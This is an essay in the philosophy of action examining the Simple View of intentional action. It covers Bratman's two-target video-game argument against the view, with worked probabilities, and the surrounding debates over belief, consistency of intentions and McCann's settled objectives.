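# Trying without intending: the Simple View of intentional action and Bratman's video-game case

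## Intending, trying and doing something intentionally

The Simple View is the thesis, in the philosophy of action, that anyone who does something intentionally must also intend to do it. Michael Bratman (1984) named the thesis in *Two Faces of Intention* and argued that it is false. His best-known example is a video-game player who shoots at each of two targets, knowing that it is impossible to hit both. The player seems to try to hit each target, and perhaps to hit one of them intentionally, without intending to hit either. Jeff Speaks (2004) noted in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* that most of the discussion since has focused on cases like this.

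Intending, trying and doing are different things, and starting a car, an example Bratman uses, shows the difference. Suppose that at breakfast Nora intends to start her car at noon. At eleven a friend cancels lunch, so Nora leaves the car in the drive. She intended to start it but never tried. The next day she gets in and presses the start button, but the battery is flat. She intended to start the car and tried, but failed. A week later she is wiping the dashboard when her cloth catches the button and the engine starts. She has started the car, but not intentionally. Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, give a similar pair of examples, shutting a car door and shutting it on your own finger.

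In everyday speech, "trying" often suggests effort or doubt, as when people boast of winning at tennis without even trying. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, set such demanding uses aside and work with a permissive sense, in which a person can try to do something effortlessly and in full confidence of success. They argue that someone who can raise her arm at will often knows that she would succeed if she tried, whether or not she put any effort into it, and that she could hardly know this if ease or certainty ruled out trying. In the permissive sense, Nora tries to start her car every time she presses the button, even on mornings when the engine starts at once. Preparation can also count as trying in this sense. A climber who trains for Everest and buys the plane tickets, but then has to cancel because of a pandemic, has tried to climb the mountain.

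Nora's intention at breakfast also differs from the one she has as she presses the button. The first is a distal intention, an intention to do something later, and the second is a proximal intention, an intention to do something now. For Mele and colleagues, proximal intentions include intentions to continue something already under way, such as watching a film one has just thought of leaving. Bratman calls the two kinds "future-directed" and "present-directed", and John Searle drew a similar distinction between "prior intentions" and "intentions in action" in his book *Intentionality* (1983). A distal intention often gives rise to a proximal one. In an example from the philosopher Ann Bumpus, Max intends to watch *The X-Files* on Sunday, and on Sunday night he intends to turn on the television now. But a proximal intention can also arise without a distal one, as when people wave to each other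 without having planned to.

It sounds odd to say that Nora intends to start her car while she is starting it. Bratman takes this as a hint that a theory of intention should begin with distal intentions, which people have before they act, though he does not conclude that proximal intentions are unreal. He knows that this approach breaks with a tradition. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped the modern subject, had started from intentional action.

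### The Simple View and its two forms

Bratman's formula is "for me intentionally to A I must intend to A", where A stands for any action. Spelled out a little:

Necessarily, if a person does A intentionally, then at the time of acting A is among the things that person intends to do.

This requirement concerns the person's state of mind. It does not call for a separate mental event of intending before each action, so the unplanned wave is not a counterexample. Nor does it imply that a person who intends to do something will do it, as the cancelled lunch shows. Nora could intend to start the car whether or not it starts. Her intention does not relate her to a particular act of starting it, because on the morning of the flat battery there was no such act. Bratman emphasises this point. It means that if a person tries for two things in exactly the same way and achieves only one, her failure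 to achieve the other is no reason to deny that she intended it.

What counts as A depends on how one describes what the person did. In Donald Davidson's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar, all with one movement of the hand. The person turns on the light intentionally but does not alert the burglar intentionally, so the Simple View requires an intention to turn on the light but not one to alert the burglar.

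Speaks distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the view. The weak form, just given, is that intending to do A is necessary for doing A intentionally. The strong form is an analysis of intentional action, on which to do A intentionally is for one's intention to do A to cause, in the right way, one's doing A. The strong form entails the weak one, so a single case of doing A intentionally without intending to do A would refute both, but problems with the analysis need not affect the weak form.

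The analysis has at least two problems, one of which explains the phrase "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of a second man on his rope, and who knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken. His wish and belief caused him to let go, but he did not let go intentionally. The same thing can happen with an intention. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. Philosophers call this causal deviance, and they disagree about how to rule it out and whether anyone can.

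The other difficulty is that the strong form may be circular. George Wilson and Carl Ginet have suggested that to intend to do something is always to intend to do it intentionally. If so, the strong form explains intentional action by means of a state whose content already includes intentional action. Speaks finds some force in the suggestion, because if you intend to phone a friend and then dial the number by accident with the phone in your pocket, it is natural to say that you have not fulfilled your intention. But a person who intends to skip breakfast, and skips it because he forgets about it, has done what he intended without doing it intentionally. Even if Wilson and Ginet were right, it is not obvious that the circularity would be vicious. The weak form, which is the one that matters for Bratman's argument, avoids this dispute because it states only a necessary condition for intentional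 action and does not say what intentional action consists in.

The weak form is intuitively appealing. While Nora is starting her car, she surely intends to do something, and since starting the car is what she does intentionally, it is hard to see what else she would be intending. Bratman grants that common sense at first favors this view, and that many discussions in moral philosophy take it for granted. The view also has a theoretical attraction. The word "intention" covers plans for the future, the further purpose with which someone acts, and the intentional character of the action itself, and Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has different senses in these uses. If every intentional action carries out an intention to do that very thing, a single state of mind connects intentional action to plans for the future, and the theory needs nothing else to connect them.

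Some philosophers have reached the Simple View through claims about the will. If whoever does A intentionally wills to do A, and willing to do A is just having a proximal intention to do it, then the Simple View follows. Bratman finds the second claim in Bruce Aune's *Reason and Action* (1977) and thinks that something like it guides Searle. He names both as holders of the Simple View or something equivalent. In *The Intention/Volition Debate*, Adams and Mele (1992) question the need for acts of will, arguing that intention, trying and feedback of information can together fill the main roles that philosophers had given to the will.

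Searle attributed the rejection of the Simple View to a confusion between prior intentions and intentions in action. Bratman replied that his objection does not involve this confusion, which seems fair, since his argument concerns what the player intends at the moment of shooting. After Bratman's article appeared, Frederick Adams and Hugh McCann defended the view, as did J. L. A. Garcia in *The intentional and the intended* (1990), but they have remained in the minority. Mele and colleagues treat the view as already refuted on theoretical grounds, and cite Bratman's video game as the reason.

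Bratman rejects the Simple View but still holds that a person who does A intentionally must intend something, though not necessarily A. Some philosophers go further and explain intentional action by the agent's desires and beliefs alone. Mele and colleagues call Bratman's position the Single Phenomenon View and contrast it with the Simple View. In 1984 Bratman used the name more broadly, for any theory on which intentional action and the state of intention involve some common state, so the Simple View is one version of it.

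### Intentions as parts of plans

Bratman's objection comes from his planning theory, an account of what intentions are for. People have limited time to think and a great need to coordinate with one another and with their future selves. Plans make such coordination possible, and intentions are typically the elements of plans.

Suppose Nora decides on Monday to drive to her sister's on Saturday. She stops comparing the car with the train, even if the two had looked equally good, and does not reopen the question unless something new turns up. She now has to work out such things as when to leave and whether to replace the battery first. If a neighbour asks to borrow the car on Saturday, she does not need to weigh the request against the visit, because lending the car does not fit with what she already intends. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasizes that such intentions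 resist reconsideration, and he thinks this resistance is often a matter of habit and involves no fresh deliberation. A mere desire to see her sister would have had none of these effects, since she could have had that desire for months without planning a trip.

From this coordinating role Bratman derives a demand for consistency. Intentions help a person coordinate only if they fit together into a larger plan, and a larger plan is of little use if it is impossible to carry out the whole of it. The plan also has to suit the world the person is in, which for practical purposes means the world as she believes it to be. So Bratman defines two kinds of consistency. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they would all fit into one overall plan that is internally consistent. They are strongly consistent, relative to her beliefs, if they would all fit into one overall plan that is consistent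 with those beliefs. Let *I* be the proposition that she carries out every one of her intentions, and *B* the proposition that all her beliefs are true. Then, roughly:

- weak consistency: *I* is possible;
- strong consistency: *I* and *B* are possible together.

Bratman gives the example of a day on which he would like to play basketball and to finish the paper he is writing, but knows he cannot do both. Wanting both is not irrational, but he says that intending both would be a form of irrationality open to criticism. The two intentions would violate strong consistency only because he believes he cannot do both that day. They would still be weakly consistent, since playing basketball and finishing a paper do not contradict each other, and he might manage both on a longer day.

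Desires are exempt from the demand because they don't settle what to do. He can want both to play and to finish the paper today while he decides between them. Once he intends to play, he starts to arrange the afternoon around the game. If he also intended to finish the paper today, he would be arranging the same afternoon around writing. Hopes are an intermediate case. Gilbert Harman observed that it is irrational to hope for each of two inconsistent things, but, as Speaks points out, it is not irrational to hope for something you believe will not happen. So hopes seem to be subject to weak consistency but not strong consistency.

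Bratman claims only that, other things equal, a person would be irrational to have intentions that fail the test of strong consistency, not that she cannot have them. The test also does not require her to be confident of success. On a freezing morning Nora may doubt that the car will start and still intend to start it, because her beliefs do not rule out success. Some philosophers, including Harman and Paul Grice, have held that a person intends to do something only if she believes that she will do it. Bratman is sceptical of that stronger claim, and his argument does not depend on it.

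If doing A intentionally requires intending to do A, as the Simple View holds, then the demands on intentions apply to everything people do intentionally. This is a problem for the view because it may be reasonable to pursue two things at once while knowing that only one of them is attainable. Bratman rejects the Simple View, relying on the idea that the player can try to hit each target without intending to hit it. Speaks suspects that anyone drawn to the Simple View will think that trying to do A also requires intending to do A, and so will not be persuaded by Bratman's appeal to trying. Kirk Ludwig's *Let me go and try* (2021) equates trying to do something with doing something else "with the intention of" doing it, whereas Holguín and Lederman maintain that a person can try her hardest to do what she has no intention of doing.

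## Bratman's two-target video game and the argument built on it

Bratman adapted his example from a case that the philosopher Robert Audi sketched. The example has three stages, and only the last poses a problem for the Simple View.

In the first stage, a player sits at a single video game and has to guide a "missile" into a target. She is good at such games, but this one is difficult and she doubts she will succeed. She aims at the target and hits it in just the way she was trying to.

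Bratman thinks the player hits the target intentionally. She wanted to hit it, unlike someone who aims at the target only because she wants her missile to land several inches to its right and knows that her shots drift. If that person's missile went straight into the target, she would have hit it by mistake. The player also guided her missile by watching the target, succeeded more through skill than luck, and stopped trying because she saw that she had hit it. Her doubts do not make the hit unintentional, since people often do intentionally what they were unsure they could do. On the Simple View, she must also have intended to hit the target. So far that is acceptable, because she can doubt that she will hit the target without believing that she will miss, so the intention does not violate strong consistency.

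In the second stage, the player, who is ambidextrous, adds a second machine with its own target and plays both games at once, one with each hand. The games are independent and difficult, and she doubts she will succeed at either. She misses target 2 but hits target 1 as skilfully as before. Missing target 2 does not make her hitting target 1 any less intentional, so on the Simple View she intended to hit target 1.

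She must then have intended to hit target 2 as well. She tried just as hard to hit it, with the same skill and the same weak confidence, and the only difference is that she missed. But a person can intend to do something and fail, as Nora did on the morning of the flat battery. A defender of the Simple View therefore has to say that the player intended to hit each target. This too is no problem for the view, because nothing prevented her from hitting both.

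The third stage, the two-target case, connects the machines. If both missiles are about to strike at the same moment, both machines shut down. The player knows this, and knows that she can hit either target but not both. She gets a reward for hitting either one. Both targets stay in view, so if she hits one, she will see which. She judges that the better chance of hitting a target outweighs the risk of a shutdown, so she plays both games again. She again hits target 1, through her skill and in the way she was trying to.

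She is trying to hit target 1 and trying to hit target 2, but she is not trying to hit both, which she knows is impossible and would earn her nothing. She uses her hands and eyes as she did in the second stage, and she wants each hit as she did then. The only differences are that the machines are now linked and that she knows it. As a result, she could not carry out both an intention to hit target 1 and an intention to hit target 2, a pair that was harmless before.

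### The argument step by step

Bratman presents the argument in continuous prose. It can take this form:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. She intends to hit target 1 if and only if she intends to hit target 2.
3. She believes that she cannot hit both.
4. If she intended to hit each target while believing that she could not hit both, she would be irrational in a way that is open to criticism.
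5. She is not irrational in that way.
6. So she does not intend to hit target 1. (From 2, 3, 4 and 5.)
7. So the Simple View is false. (From 1 and 6.)

The argument is valid. Suppose she intended to hit target 1. By premise 2 she would also intend to hit target 2, and by premises 3 and 4 she would then be irrational, which contradicts premise 5. So she does not intend to hit target 1, and by the same reasoning she does not intend to hit target 2. But she hits target 1 intentionally, which on the Simple View requires intending to hit it.

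Speaks gives a shorter version with three numbered premises: the intentional hit, the symmetry between the targets, and strong consistency. Strictly, symmetry and strong consistency show only that a player with these beliefs would be open to criticism if she intended to hit either target. The conclusion that she has neither intention also requires the premise that she is not open to criticism, which Speaks states when introducing the argument but does not number.

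Premise 4 also goes a little beyond the general demand for strong consistency. Bratman holds that people's intentions should be strongly consistent *other things equal*, whereas premise 4 is an unqualified claim about this player. To derive the premise from the demand, he has to assume that nothing in her situation suspends the demand. Núñez (2020) reports in *An alternative norm of intention consistency* that some philosophers deny this and think that she can rationally intend both hits.

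For premise 5, Bratman needs only that someone could play both linked games, hit target 1 intentionally and not be irrational, because one possible exception is enough to refute the Simple View. He does not have to claim that everyone who plays the games this way lacks the two intentions. Perhaps some confused player intends to hit target 1 and also intends to hit target 2. She would be irrational, but she would not be a counterexample to the Simple View.

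The symmetry in premise 2 needs defending because equal reasons do not always produce equal intentions. On Bratman's theory, people can settle on one of two equally attractive options, as Nora settled on driving to her sister's when the train looked just as good. So the player could have settled on target 1. But she would then have had good reason to leave the second machine alone, since a hit on target 2 could only get in the way of hitting target 1. The player in the example gives both missiles the same care and would be equally pleased with either hit, so the symmetry is in how she plays as well as in what she wants. Her success does not break the symmetry either, because nothing distinguishes the two attempts until one of the missiles arrives, and by then she has already had whatever intentions guided them.

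### When it pays to play both games

Bratman thinks it perfectly reasonable to give each game a try. He offers no figures, but some invented ones show how this could be so. Suppose that if the player gives one game her whole attention, she has a 0.3 chance of hitting its target. When she plays both, her divided attention reduces her chance to 0.25 for each. Suppose also that the two attempts are independent, so that how she fares with one hand makes no difference to how she fares with the other, and that whenever both shots would have succeeded the machines shut down and she gets nothing. Her chances when she plays both are then:

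- one hit and the reward: (0.25 × 0.75) + (0.75 × 0.25) = 0.375;
- a shutdown: 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625;
- two misses: 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

Playing both games raises her chance of the reward from 0.3 to 0.375, even though she plays each one worse. If the reward is $100, she wins an average of $37.50 a round instead of $30. She loses one round in sixteen to the shutdown.

More generally, let *p* be her chance of a hit when she plays one game alone and *q* her chance in each game when she plays both. Playing both is better when 2*q*(1 − *q*) is greater than *p*. If *p* is 0.3, playing both remains better until *q* falls to about 0.184.

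Suppose instead that she is ambidextrous enough to play both games without losing any accuracy. Then *q* equals *p*, and playing both is better when 2*p*(1 − *p*) > *p*. Dividing both sides by *p* gives 2(1 − *p*) > 1, which holds only when *p* is less than one half.

| Chance of a hit in each game | Reward if she plays one | Reward if she plays both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
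| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

A very good player loses her advantage when she plays both games, because she hits both targets too often and the games shut down. Her chance of hitting exactly one target, 2*q*(1 − *q*), is never more than one half, so a player with a better than even chance in a single game should never play both under these rules. It therefore matters that Bratman's player finds the games difficult. If she were confident, she would do better to choose one machine, and we could then say without difficulty that she intended to hit its target.

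These rules are harsher than Bratman's, because his machines shut down only when both missiles are about to strike at the same moment. Núñez uses a version with no penalty, in which a player with two guns wins by hitting either target and the first hit ends the game. If she shoots at both with a 0.25 chance of hitting each, her chance of winning is 1 − (0.75 × 0.75), or 0.4375, since she loses only if she misses both. In this version, a player whose accuracy does not suffer gains by shooting at both targets, however good she is. The argument against the Simple View works equally well without the shutdown, because she still knows that she cannot hit both.

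The figures support the claim that *shooting* at both targets is sensible, but they alone don't settle whether a player who does so intends to hit each one. A philosopher who believes the player has both intentions could use the same figures to argue that the player has good reason to have them.

### Whether she hits target 1 intentionally

A defender of the Simple View might instead reject premise 1 and argue that the only thing the player does intentionally is hit *one of the two targets*. The Simple View would then require only an intention to hit one of the two, which she can have without inconsistency. This reply would save both the Simple View and strong consistency, and it has some plausibility. She earns the same reward for either target and does not mind which she hits. People also often do something intentionally under one description but not under another, like the person who intentionally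 turned on the light and alerted the burglar without meaning to.

Bratman agrees that the reply is plausible for some cases that resemble his, and he describes three of them.

In one case, you have a single target. You know that it is either target 1 or target 2, but you can't tell which because the label is on the back. You also know that there is a reward for hitting either. You shoot and hit it, and it turns out to be target 1. In one natural sense of "trying", you were trying to hit whichever target was there, not target 1 in particular. You also didn't know that you were hitting target 1. So it is plausible that you intentionally hit one of the two targets but did not intentionally hit target 1.

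In another case, both targets are in view but close together, and you have only one gun. You are not skilled enough to single out either target, so you aim toward the pair and hope to hit one of them. If you hit target 1, it again seems right to say that you intentionally hit one of the two, but not that you intentionally hit target 1.

The last variation came from the editors of the journal that published Bratman's article. The player still has two linked games, but the machine shows only that she has hit a target, not which one. Bratman allows that here too it may be plausible to insist that she intentionally hits only one of the two.

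The two-target case differs from the cases of the unlabelled target and the close pair because the player makes two separate attempts, with each hand responding to its own target. If the missile for target 1 begins to stray, she corrects it using what she sees of target 1, not target 2. With the close pair, she uses a single shot for both targets, and nothing she does is directed at one more than the other. Bratman adds that she wants to hit target 1, that she succeeds in the way she was trying to, and that her success depends on her skill.

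Bratman also mentions that the player stops trying to hit target 1 because she sees that she has hit *that* target, and not merely because she learns that she has hit something. He acknowledges that she would also have given up on target 1 if she had hit target 2, since she knows the machines are connected, but in fact she stops because she sees target 1 hit. Given all these features, Bratman finds it too weak to say only that she intentionally hit one of the targets.

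An opponent might not share this judgement about the case, but the earlier stages make it hard to resist. All of Bratman's features were present in both of those stages, and a defender of the Simple View has no reason to deny that the player hit the target intentionally in the first. Someone who accepts the earlier hits as intentional but rejects the third has to explain how the connection between the machines makes the difference. The connection affected her decision to play both games, because she had to weigh the risk of a shutdown, but it did not affect how she brought the missile to target 1.

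The two descriptions are also compatible. The player may well have hit one of the two targets intentionally, but she did that *by* hitting target 1, much as a person turns on a light by flipping a switch. Her skill is steering a missile into a particular target that she can see, and she has no further skill of hitting one target or another. A defender of the Simple View must show that she did not intentionally hit target 1, and showing that she intentionally hit one of the two is not enough.

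Bratman's concession about the machine that does not report which target the player hit seems the most doubtful of the three. That player still makes two attempts, and each target still guides one of them. She differs from the player in the two-target case only in what she finds out at the end, and it would be surprising if this alone settled whether she hit target 1 intentionally. A mistake here would not hurt Bratman's argument, because he claims only that his features together are enough to make the hit intentional, not that each is necessary. If the player with the less informative machine also hits target 1 intentionally, the Simple View has another counterexample.

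### The older argument from belief

Gilbert Harman had attacked the Simple View in 1976 with a different argument that needs only a single target. Its first premise is the belief requirement that he and Paul Grice defended: a person intends to do something only if she believes she will do it. Its second premise is that people sometimes do things intentionally while doubting that they are doing them. If both are true, people sometimes do things intentionally without intending to do them.

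The argument applies to the first stage of the video-game example. The player doubts that she will hit the target, so by the belief requirement she does not intend to hit it, yet if she succeeds she hits it intentionally. The argument also applies to the two-target case. Under the rules of the numerical illustration, playing both games makes sense only for someone who has a less than even chance of hitting each target, and such a person would hardly believe of either target that she would hit it.

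Grice supported the belief requirement with an example. A man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, and a friend remarks that he will enjoy it. The man replies that he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. The friend is baffled and thinks the man should have said that he intended to go if he was not in prison, or that he hoped to go. Speaks points out that it would be just as odd for the man to say that he believed he would go and then that he might not, and the belief requirement would explain the similarity. Harman's reasons had more to do with planning. Once people intend to do something, they plan their other actions on the assumption that they will do it, which is easy to understand if they believe that they will.

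Bratman supports the other premise with an example from a 1978 essay by Davidson, reprinted in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A man writing with carbon paper under his page presses hard in order to make ten legible copies. He neither knows nor is confident that he is succeeding. But if he is in fact making ten legible copies, Davidson says, he is certainly doing so intentionally. Bratman changes the example to a typewriter and states conditions that Davidson leaves unstated: the person wants to make ten copies, makes them in the way he was trying to, and does so through his skill. These conditions help exclude flukes, such as a tenth copy that is legible only because somebody leaned on the stack.

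The carbon copies have become a standard example in a related debate over Anscombe's view that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, calls the case the most famous counterexample to that view. Kneer, who defends Anscombe, says in *Success and Knowledge in action* that philosophers have almost universally rejected her claim because of it. Shepherd and Carter (2022) accept that Davidson may be right about the case, but they think it leaves room for doubt and construct a new one. The example also strengthens the suspicion about Bratman's third contrast case. The writer cannot see the bottom copy as he writes. If he can still make ten copies intentionally, it is unclear why the player should need to learn which target she has hit.

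Bratman accepts that people can do things intentionally while doubting that they are doing them, and he has reservations about the belief requirement. Suppose he plans to stop at a bookstore on his way home. He knows that he is absent-minded, especially when cycling on "automatic pilot". If he thought about it, he would be sceptical that he will stop, because he may well forget. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't. Still, it seems natural to say that he intends to stop.

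Davidson had already argued against the belief requirement, and his arguments reinforce the bookstore example. He thinks the man in Grice's conversation spoke accurately but misleadingly. A person can consistently announce an intention to go somewhere and admit in the same breath that he might not make it, though a listener may need to hear more. If the man had to mention prison to state his intention correctly, he would also have to mention everything else that might keep him away, which nobody could do. Davidson suggests that the act of *telling* someone what one intends misleads philosophers. A person who says "I intend to come" to someone relying on her represents herself as believing that she will, but this implication may come from saying it rather than from the intention itself.

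Davidson adds that people's reasons for intending to do something are generally not reasons for believing they will do it. A sailor who sees a squall coming intends to reef the mainsail so that the boat won't capsize. The danger of capsizing is a reason to reef the sail, but it is not in itself evidence that he will. Davidson regards this as the strongest argument against identifying an intention with a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler defend the identification in *Intending is Believing*. They hold that to intend to do something just is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it, and that practical reasoning can make such a belief rational. If they are right, the carbon copier does not intend to make ten copies, and anyone who agrees that he makes them intentionally must give up the Simple View even without the two-target case.

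Davidson draws a different lesson from the same example. He thinks the writer *does* intend to make ten copies without believing that he is succeeding, and concludes that intending does not require belief. This is why Bratman does not rely on the older argument. It shows that one cannot consistently accept the Simple View, the belief requirement and the verdict on the carbon copies. A critic will give up the Simple View, but a defender can give up the belief requirement instead. The bookstore example makes that a reasonable choice, since it suggests that the belief requirement is at least no more obvious than the Simple View.

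Bratman thinks that strong consistency is much harder to give up. His account of what plans are for supports it, and it is a weaker requirement than the belief requirement. Suppose Bratman fully believes that he will not stop at the bookstore. The belief requirement implies that he cannot intend to stop there, while strong consistency implies only that, other things equal, he would be irrational to intend it. So finding somebody who intends what he believes he won't do is not enough to refute strong consistency.

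But the belief requirement would have been useful to Bratman in another way. Grice held that an intention consists of an act of will together with the belief that one will do the thing as a result. This explains why a person should not intend two things she believes to be incompatible, because she would believe that she will do each of them while also believing that she cannot do both. Bratman acknowledges this as a virtue of Grice's view. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, objects that if intending does not require belief, it is not obvious why intentions have to be consistent, or how they help people to coordinate. Bratman has to explain the need for consistency entirely by the needs of planning.

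Bratman objects to a weaker belief requirement, on which a person intends to do something only if she thinks it more likely than not that she will do it. He argues that this would prevent people from combining their intentions into larger plans. Suppose Nora thinks it 60 per cent likely that she will paint the shed on Saturday and 60 per cent likely that she will visit her aunt on Sunday, and that neither affects the other. She could intend each, but she would think it only 36 per cent likely that she will do both, so she could not intend to do both. A theory that ties intentions to planning should not have that result. The weaker requirement would not help the Simple View either, since the player in the first game may think she will probably miss.

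Alonso (2020), in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, discusses a further proposal to answer Davidson's and Bratman's examples by replacing full belief with partial belief, or some degree of confidence. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare apply such degrees to the video game. In their numerical illustration, the player should be 0.1875 confident of winning by hitting target 1, 0.1875 confident of winning by hitting target 2, and have no confidence that she will hit both. This is coherent, just as it is coherent to give two horses in the same race some chance of winning. If intending to hit a target required only a modest degree of confidence, she could meet the requirement for each target without any conflict between her degrees of confidence. So such a requirement, unlike Grice's, could not explain why she should not intend both hits.

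## Whether a rational player may intend both hits

Bratman's argument depends on the premise that a player who knows she cannot hit both targets would be irrational to intend to hit each. He expected defenders of the Simple View to attack this premise and answered two objections to it.

One objection is that strong consistency applies only to distal intentions. The demand comes from the need to plan for the future, whereas the player's intentions, if she has them, are proximal. On this view, it may have been irrational to plan yesterday to hit each target, but it is not irrational to intend both hits now. Bratman replies that some proximal intentions still belong to larger plans. If someone decides at breakfast to play the games in the afternoon, her distal intention becomes proximal that afternoon, but it still has to fit with the rest of her day. He also finds it implausible that some intentions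 should escape a demand that applies to most others. We hold beliefs about the present and the future to the same standard of consistency, and he sees no reason to treat intentions differently.

The point about larger plans applies to only some players. Someone who wanders past the machines and starts shooting on impulse has no plan for the day that includes hitting target 1. Even a player who planned her afternoon carefully has probably planned only to play the games and leave by five. For such players, Bratman has to rely on the comparison with belief, and philosophers disagree about how consistent a rational person's beliefs must be.

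A defender of the Simple View might instead accept a general presumption against inconsistent intentions but argue that the reward outweighs it, because the player wants the prize and intending both hits is the best way to get it. Bratman answers that she does not need these intentions to win. She needs only to try for each target. Perhaps this requires her to intend something, such as to try for each, but she need not intend outright to hit either. Since the two intentions would gain her nothing, the presumption against them stands. He allows in a footnote that some people, through peculiarities of character, might have to intend each of two incompatible goals in order to pursue them well. For example, a player's hand might shake unless she has made up her mind to hit what she is aiming at. This does not defeat Bratman's argument, which needs only one player who can pursue both targets well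 without such intentions.

This answer fails if trying to hit a target involves intending to hit it. The player then could not play both games without having both intentions, so her reason to play the games would also be a reason to have the intentions.

### McCann's settled objectives

Hugh McCann defended the Simple View against Bratman in *Rationality and the Range of Intention* (1986) and *Settled Objectives and Rational Constraints* (1991), and returned to the consistency of rational intentions in the collection *The Works of Agency* (1998). Núñez summarises two arguments of the kind McCann gave. The first is that it can be rational to try for each target, and that trying to do something implies intending to do it. The second appeals instead to settled objectives, which are goals one has stopped deliberating about and adopted for pursuit. On this argument, to intend something is to have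 it as a settled objective. The player has settled on hitting target 1 and is steering a missile towards it, and the same is true of target 2. Since it is rational for her to have both goals, it is also rational for her to intend both hits.

McCann also argued that denying this creates problems. If the player does not intend to hit target 1, some other state of mind must give her that objective and guide her actions. Philosophers must then either add a new state to their theories or assign this role to desires and beliefs, which invites the theory that intentions are nothing more than desires and beliefs. They must also say that it can be rational to seek a goal but irrational to intend it. And the substitute for intention will be subject to the same constraints as intention, which leaves no reason to distinguish the two.

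Whether the player has *settled* on hitting target 1 depends on what settling involves. When Nora decided to drive to her sister's, she stopped reopening the question, worked out how to get there, and turned down plans that did not fit. The player likewise doesn't keep asking herself whether to go for target 1, and she is constantly working out how to steer. But her goal of hitting target 1 does not lead her to turn down the incompatible goal of hitting target 2. Bratman can say that someone who picks target 1 and ignores the other machine has settled on hitting target 1, while the player in his example has only settled on giving both games a try.

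McCann could reply that the two people have the same objective and that one of them also has another. This is hard to refute by comparing their other plans. Suppose the prize for hitting target 1 is a concert ticket for Friday. The woman playing both games would not book a babysitter for Friday before she shoots. But neither would a woman playing a single difficult game who expects to miss, and Bratman has no objection to saying that *she* intends to hit her target. So, as far as Bratman has shown, a person can intend a goal that is too uncertain to build plans on.

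The objection that Bratman multiplies states of mind is weaker. His theory already includes desires, and he has independent grounds for distinguishing intentions from them. Even if a desire can guide the player's hand towards target 1, it does not follow that desires can do everything intentions do. Bratman can also accept that it is sometimes rational to seek what it would be irrational to intend. That sounds odd only if seeking a goal and intending it are the same thing, which is the point in dispute.

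McCann's claim about shared constraints is harder to answer. We can call the substitute state *aiming*. Someone who aims to play basketball this afternoon and aims to finish a paper then too, knowing he cannot do both, seems just as muddled as someone who intends both. So there seems to be a rule against incompatible aims too. If the rule applies to the player, she is irrational, which almost nobody believes. If it makes an exception for her, McCann can ask why the rule for intentions should not make the same one.

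Bratman could answer that the two rules exist for different reasons. Incompatible aims are usually a mistake because they waste effort, as when time spent playing basketball is taken from writing the paper. The player wastes little effort, because she has a hand free for each target and her second chance more than makes up for her divided attention. Incompatible intentions would be a mistake even when pursuing both goals wastes no effort, because they spoil a person's plans. Suppose Nora applies to a housing association for a flat in Leeds and another in York, knowing that each applicant gets at most one offer. It is sensible for her to fill in both forms with equal care. But she would be making a mistake if she then started to arrange her life around living in each city, and paid a removal firm a deposit for each move. On Bratman's theory, intending to live in both places would commit her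 to arrangements of this kind.

In Bratman's flats example, incompatible aims are harmless but incompatible intentions are not. However, the example concerns distal intentions. The video-game player's two intentions would last only a few seconds, and the player may have no further plan for them to disrupt. McCann's argument is most convincing for brief proximal intentions like these, where Bratman's appeal to planning has the least support.

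Sverdlik (1996), in *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'*, also rejects Bratman's argument, though he believes there are other reasons to think the Simple View false. Bratman uses a widely accepted principle about forming intentions rationally, and Sverdlik suggests that a special sort of example casts doubt on it. He also observes that Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), called the consistency requirement "defeasible" in "special circumstances" without specifying them.

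The omission matters because the player may be one of the exceptions. Her situation is unusual because she can pursue two difficult and incompatible goals at the same time, and doing so improves her prospects. If this is enough to suspend the requirement, the two-target case does not refute the Simple View, though a philosopher could still reject the view because of Harman's argument from belief.

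### Whether consistency is a separate requirement

Niko Kolodny went further in *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008) and denied that rationality requires consistent intentions. On his view, people have reasons for and against particular intentions, and there is no additional requirement that the intentions be consistent. He offers an error theory to explain why there seems to be one. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman traces this challenge back to McCann's 1991 article and through Joseph Raz's *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005).

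The choice between basketball and the paper shows how such an explanation can work. If the man has better reason to do one, intending to do the other is a mistake, whatever else he intends. If the reasons are equally good, he may choose either, but if he intends both, he is likely to book a court he never uses or stop writing mid-paragraph. So in ordinary cases, someone with inconsistent intentions has at least one that his reasons do not support. Because this happens so regularly, we can easily suppose that the inconsistency is itself a fault.

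The player in the two-target case has good reason to pursue each hit, and she does better by pursuing both. If her reasons for pursuing a hit are also reasons for intending it, neither intention is a mistake, and the only remaining complaint is that the two are inconsistent. Kolodny calls this kind of consistency "psychic tidiness", and one can fairly ask why the player should want it when it would reduce her chance at the prize. Bratman can reply, as before, that she keeps her full chance by trying for each target without intending to hit either. But if consistency has no importance of its own, she still has no reason to avoid the intentions.

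A critic can accept that consistent intentions help people coordinate but point out that a generally useful habit may not be worth keeping on every occasion. Rule consequentialism, the theory that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, faces the same objection when breaking a rule would plainly do more good. In a summary of his lectures, Bratman (2016) grants that inconsistent intentions can sometimes seem a better way to pursue one's ends. He lists a two-level defence modelled on rule consequentialism among the possible responses, along with the sceptical view that the norm of consistency is a myth.

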